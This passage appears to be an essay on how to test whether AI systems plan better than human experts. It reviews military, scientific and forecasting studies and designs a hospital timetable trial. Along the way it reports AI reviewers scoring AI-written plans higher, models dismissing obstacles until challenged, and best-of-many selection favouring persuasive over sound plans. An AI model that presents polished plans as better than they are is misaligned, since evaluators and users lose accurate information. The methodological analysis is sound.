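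An earlier experiment in the same series had a less clear result. AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, which made the AI about 400 times as fast per plan. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that some of the AI plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War still reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true if the human plans failed about as often.

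Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. The U.S. Department of War mentions one algorithm with a validity of 70%, and at that rate 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty. Generating plans this fast is useful only if somebody can quickly find the good ones. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the latest event in the series, which tested human crews working with AI tools. Such a test doesn't show whether the tools plan better than the crews.

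*AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, shows how much a result about scientific planning can depend on the reviewers. The study started with eight research projects conceived by experts. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too. Four people and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

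| Reviewers | Human plans | ChatGPT's plans | Claude's plans | DeepSeek's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3.52 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.63 | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.66 | 4.16 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers scored the AI and human plans as a tie, with the AI plans averaging 3.51. The AI reviewers scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the human plans and preferred them in all eight projects. The human and AI reviewers disagreed most about ChatGPT's plans, which the humans scored lowest and both AI reviewers scored highest. Using a judge from another developer would not have removed this bias, since Claude scored ChatGPT's plans above its own.

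The AI reviewers may have rewarded presentation. They gave the AI plans average scores of 4.75 to 5.00 for clarity and structure, and the human plans 3.75. The human reviewers gave the AI plans their lowest marks for feasibility, timelines and awareness of risk. But nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show which panel was right.

The tie is weak evidence that AI and people plan equally well. Scores varied enough across the eight projects that either side could be about half a point better. The human reviewers were co-authors of the paper, and they recognised 79% of the AI plans as AI-written, so the blinding was only partly successful. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but one human plan scored only 2.4, which pulled down the human average.

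Liu and colleagues found that the AI plans' advantage was greatest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of this is arithmetic, because the human score is subtracted to calculate the advantage. Even if the scores of all four plans for a project were unrelated, the published spreads would give a correlation of about −0.9. Still, researchers can make an AI look like an expert planner by comparing it with experts who put little effort into their plans.

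### Teams that all used the model

Some exercises have expert graders but no human baseline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, and independent experts graded the plans. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

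The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is plausible, and seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise can't rule out that the generalists might have come close to the specialists anyway. The exercise provides even less evidence about whether the model plans better than people, since people took part in making every plan.

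The same system card describes reviews by experts who tested whether the model could help with dangerous projects. They scored its usefulness from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the scores partly reflect how well each person used it.

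Reviewers found the model very strong at logistics, but Anthropic lists "poor strategic judgment" among its weaknesses. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it dismissed practical obstacles until challenged, then readily revised the plan. Anthropic had removed safeguards from the version tested, which may have made some of these faults more pronounced. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more errors than those who didn't. Researchers studying planning therefore have to decide in advance whether reviewers will see the model's first draft or a version that an expert has questioned, because the second also tests the expert.

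### Predictions scored by outcomes

Planners have to predict what each option would lead to. Researchers can test that skill separately, and once the outcomes are known, they can score it without expert opinion.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had about 20 models predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so neither people nor models could look up the answers. People and models saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who each compared a few pairs of projects, and three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30.

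The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated 0.74 with the money raised. The best investor's ranking correlated 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically significant, but its lead over the best investor just missed significance (p = 0.063). Gemini's score is also more likely to be inflated by luck, because it was the best of 20 models, while the investor was the best of only three. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because several other models scored above 0.60.

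The paper gives two figures for how often the best investor ranked a pair of projects correctly: 67% in the detailed results and about 60% elsewhere. The higher figure fits the correlation of 0.45 better. Gemini ranked 79% of pairs correctly, so its lead was probably about 12 percentage points. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), a University of Michigan summary, uses the lower figure, which makes the lead look larger.

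The people rank differently on another measure. Csaszar and colleagues also calculated how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers' picks raised 85% of that amount, about as much as the better models' picks, while the best investor's raised only 50%. A fund looking for a few big winners could have done well by asking the managers, despite their poor overall ranking.

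Part of the models' advantage may come from how the rankings were produced. Each model compared every project with every other one in both orders, and the researchers combined the 870 verdicts into a ranking. The investors sorted 30 printed summaries into a single order. More importantly, the models were choosing among other people's ventures, and a system could do that well without being able to design or run a successful venture. Csaszar told Smelser that "we are not saying that the 'chess moment' has arrived".

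Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, have raised similar objections to ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with a baseline superforecasters set in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those surveyed didn't think this would show that AI is better at forecasting than they are.

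One reason is that the AI systems now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgement. Several AI systems also enter every fortnight, so one may eventually beat the baseline by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this dispute, but its objections are reasonable and easy to address. The organisers could give the same new questions to current superforecasters and to one AI system chosen in advance.

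### Plans that persuade and plans that work

Reviewers can rate a plan highly even though it fails when someone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested for this by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out research ideas in language processing. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each was randomly assigned an idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

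| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after execution | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas when judged as proposals. After execution they scored lower. That difference was small enough to be chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell much further than the human ideas' scores did. The proposals alone suggested that the AI had better ideas, and the completed projects did not support that conclusion.

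Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current models may propose ideas that hold up better, but somebody would have to repeat the experiment to find out. The scores after execution are still expert opinions, though the experts were judging actual results rather than predicting them. Si and colleagues found only a weak relation between most scores before and after execution, so the reviewers' first impressions were a poor guide even within each group of ideas.

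One cause is that a proposal can leave out difficulties that people discover while doing the work. A hospital's surgery timetable can look excellent because it allows 40 minutes for an operation that usually takes an hour. Reviewers could check that figure against the hospital's records, but they might not think to check every figure that needs it.

Selecting a plan by its score can widen the gap. Suppose a model drafts 50 plans and submits the one that a judge scores highest, and that the drafts vary as much in persuasiveness as in quality. On a scale where one point is the standard deviation of quality, the winning draft will look about 3.2 points better than the average draft but will be only about 1.6 points better. If the final reviewers find the same things persuasive as the judge, they will overrate the plan by the other 1.6 points, an advantage that a human planner who writes a single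 plan doesn't get.

### A study that would be enough

A hospital timetable suits a fair test because results arrive within a week. Suppose someone claims that an AI system makes better weekly timetables than the best human schedulers when both have one hour, the same information and conventional scheduling software.

The evaluators would first have to find the best schedulers. They should look for people whose operating theatres have had few cancellations and little idle time, after allowing for the difficulty of the operations, because job titles and years of experience are poor guides. The schedulers would need time to learn the hospital's rules, and pay that depends on the quality of their timetables. If schedulers normally take a day over a timetable, the evaluators should also run the test with a full day, since a one-hour limit mainly rewards speed.

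Before either side sees any tasks, people should draw the weeks at random from several hospitals and publish the study's rules, including the system's version, tools and spending limit, the main measure of success and the number of weeks. Each side submits one timetable for each week. The system may make many drafts within its limits, but it has to choose one without help from the evaluators. If the developers want to enter six systems, as in the Air Force experiment, the winner should face a second test on new weeks.

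Reviewers then compare the two timetables for each week without knowing who made them. Human editors should put both into the same format. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human plans, which made the writing more uniform but could also have changed details or added the model's own style. After giving their verdicts, reviewers should guess which timetable came from the AI, to show how well the blinding worked. The reviewers should have no stake in the result and should not use the tested model, or a related one, to judge the timetables.

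Finally, the hospital should choose one of the two timetables at random each week and use it without telling staff who made it. It can then compare cancellations, overtime and idle theatre time. A clinician who doesn't know who made the timetable should be able to reject it if it is unsafe, and the evaluators should count each rejection as a failure. With 97 weeks for the system's timetables and 97 for the schedulers', the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If weekly idle time has a standard deviation of five hours, for example, that is a difference of two hours.

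Measuring outcomes takes much more work for research plans. If carrying out each plan took 103 hours, as in the study by Si and colleagues, testing 194 pairs of plans would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's work. Evaluators could carry out a random sample of the plans and use the results to correct the reviewers' verdicts on the rest, much as they use expert verdicts to correct a model judge. For a plan that takes two years, they would have to choose in advance some earlier results to measure, such as whether the first experiment worked, and limit the claim to those results.

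### How many pairs?

If the system and the schedulers are equally good and the reviewers are fair, the system should win about 50% of the pairs. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a true win rate of p from 50% is:

pairs = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a win rate of 60%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1, or about 13.9, which squares to about 194.

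| True win rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

A study with only eight pairs, as many as there were projects in the physics study, could detect only an overwhelming advantage.

The pairs have to be independent. If three reviewers judge each of 65 pairs, they give 195 verdicts, but the sample is still 65 pairs. Si and colleagues found that human ideas scored significantly higher than AI ideas after execution when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but not when they counted each of the 43 ideas once.

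Using the same schedulers repeatedly causes a similar problem, because some of them are easier to beat than others. If each scheduler makes ten timetables and the results for the same scheduler have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 369, and therefore about 37 top schedulers. Less skilled schedulers would be easier to find, but beating them would support only the claim that the system is better than typical professionals.

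Even a precise win rate can be hard to interpret. Suppose the system's timetable is better in 70% of weeks, and reviewers recognise the better timetable three times out of four. The system will win 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60% of the pairs. Now suppose the system and the people plan equally well, but reviewers favour the system in one pair out of five because of its polished presentation, and split evenly on the rest. The system will win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 60%. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by checking the hospital's results, but not by collecting more verdicts.

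A win rate also leaves out the size of each win and loss. A system could save ten minutes of theatre time in 60% of weeks and cause a dozen cancellations in some of the others. The evaluators should therefore also report the average result and the worst weeks.

### What a model may do in the study

The tested system has to make its timetables, and it can also forecast which will succeed if the evaluators record the forecasts before the results are known. Another model may write the analysis code if a person reads and finalises it before the results arrive. Models may also search every timetable for possible errors, provided they search both sides' timetables equally and a person confirms each error before the reviewers hear of it.

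People should choose the tasks, select the schedulers, prepare the timetables for review and give the verdicts that count. Even a model that only summarised the timetables for reviewers could make one side's sound more convincing.

An AI reviewer can still be useful if the evaluators report its verdicts separately. Comparing its verdicts with the hospital's results would show how far to trust it in later studies. It could also test whether the blinding worked. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified who wrote each of the 32 plans, which the human reviewers often failed to do. If a model can pick out the AI's timetables after the editors have reformatted them, the timetables probably still contain clues about who wrote them, and those clues may influence human reviewers even if the reviewers don't notice them.
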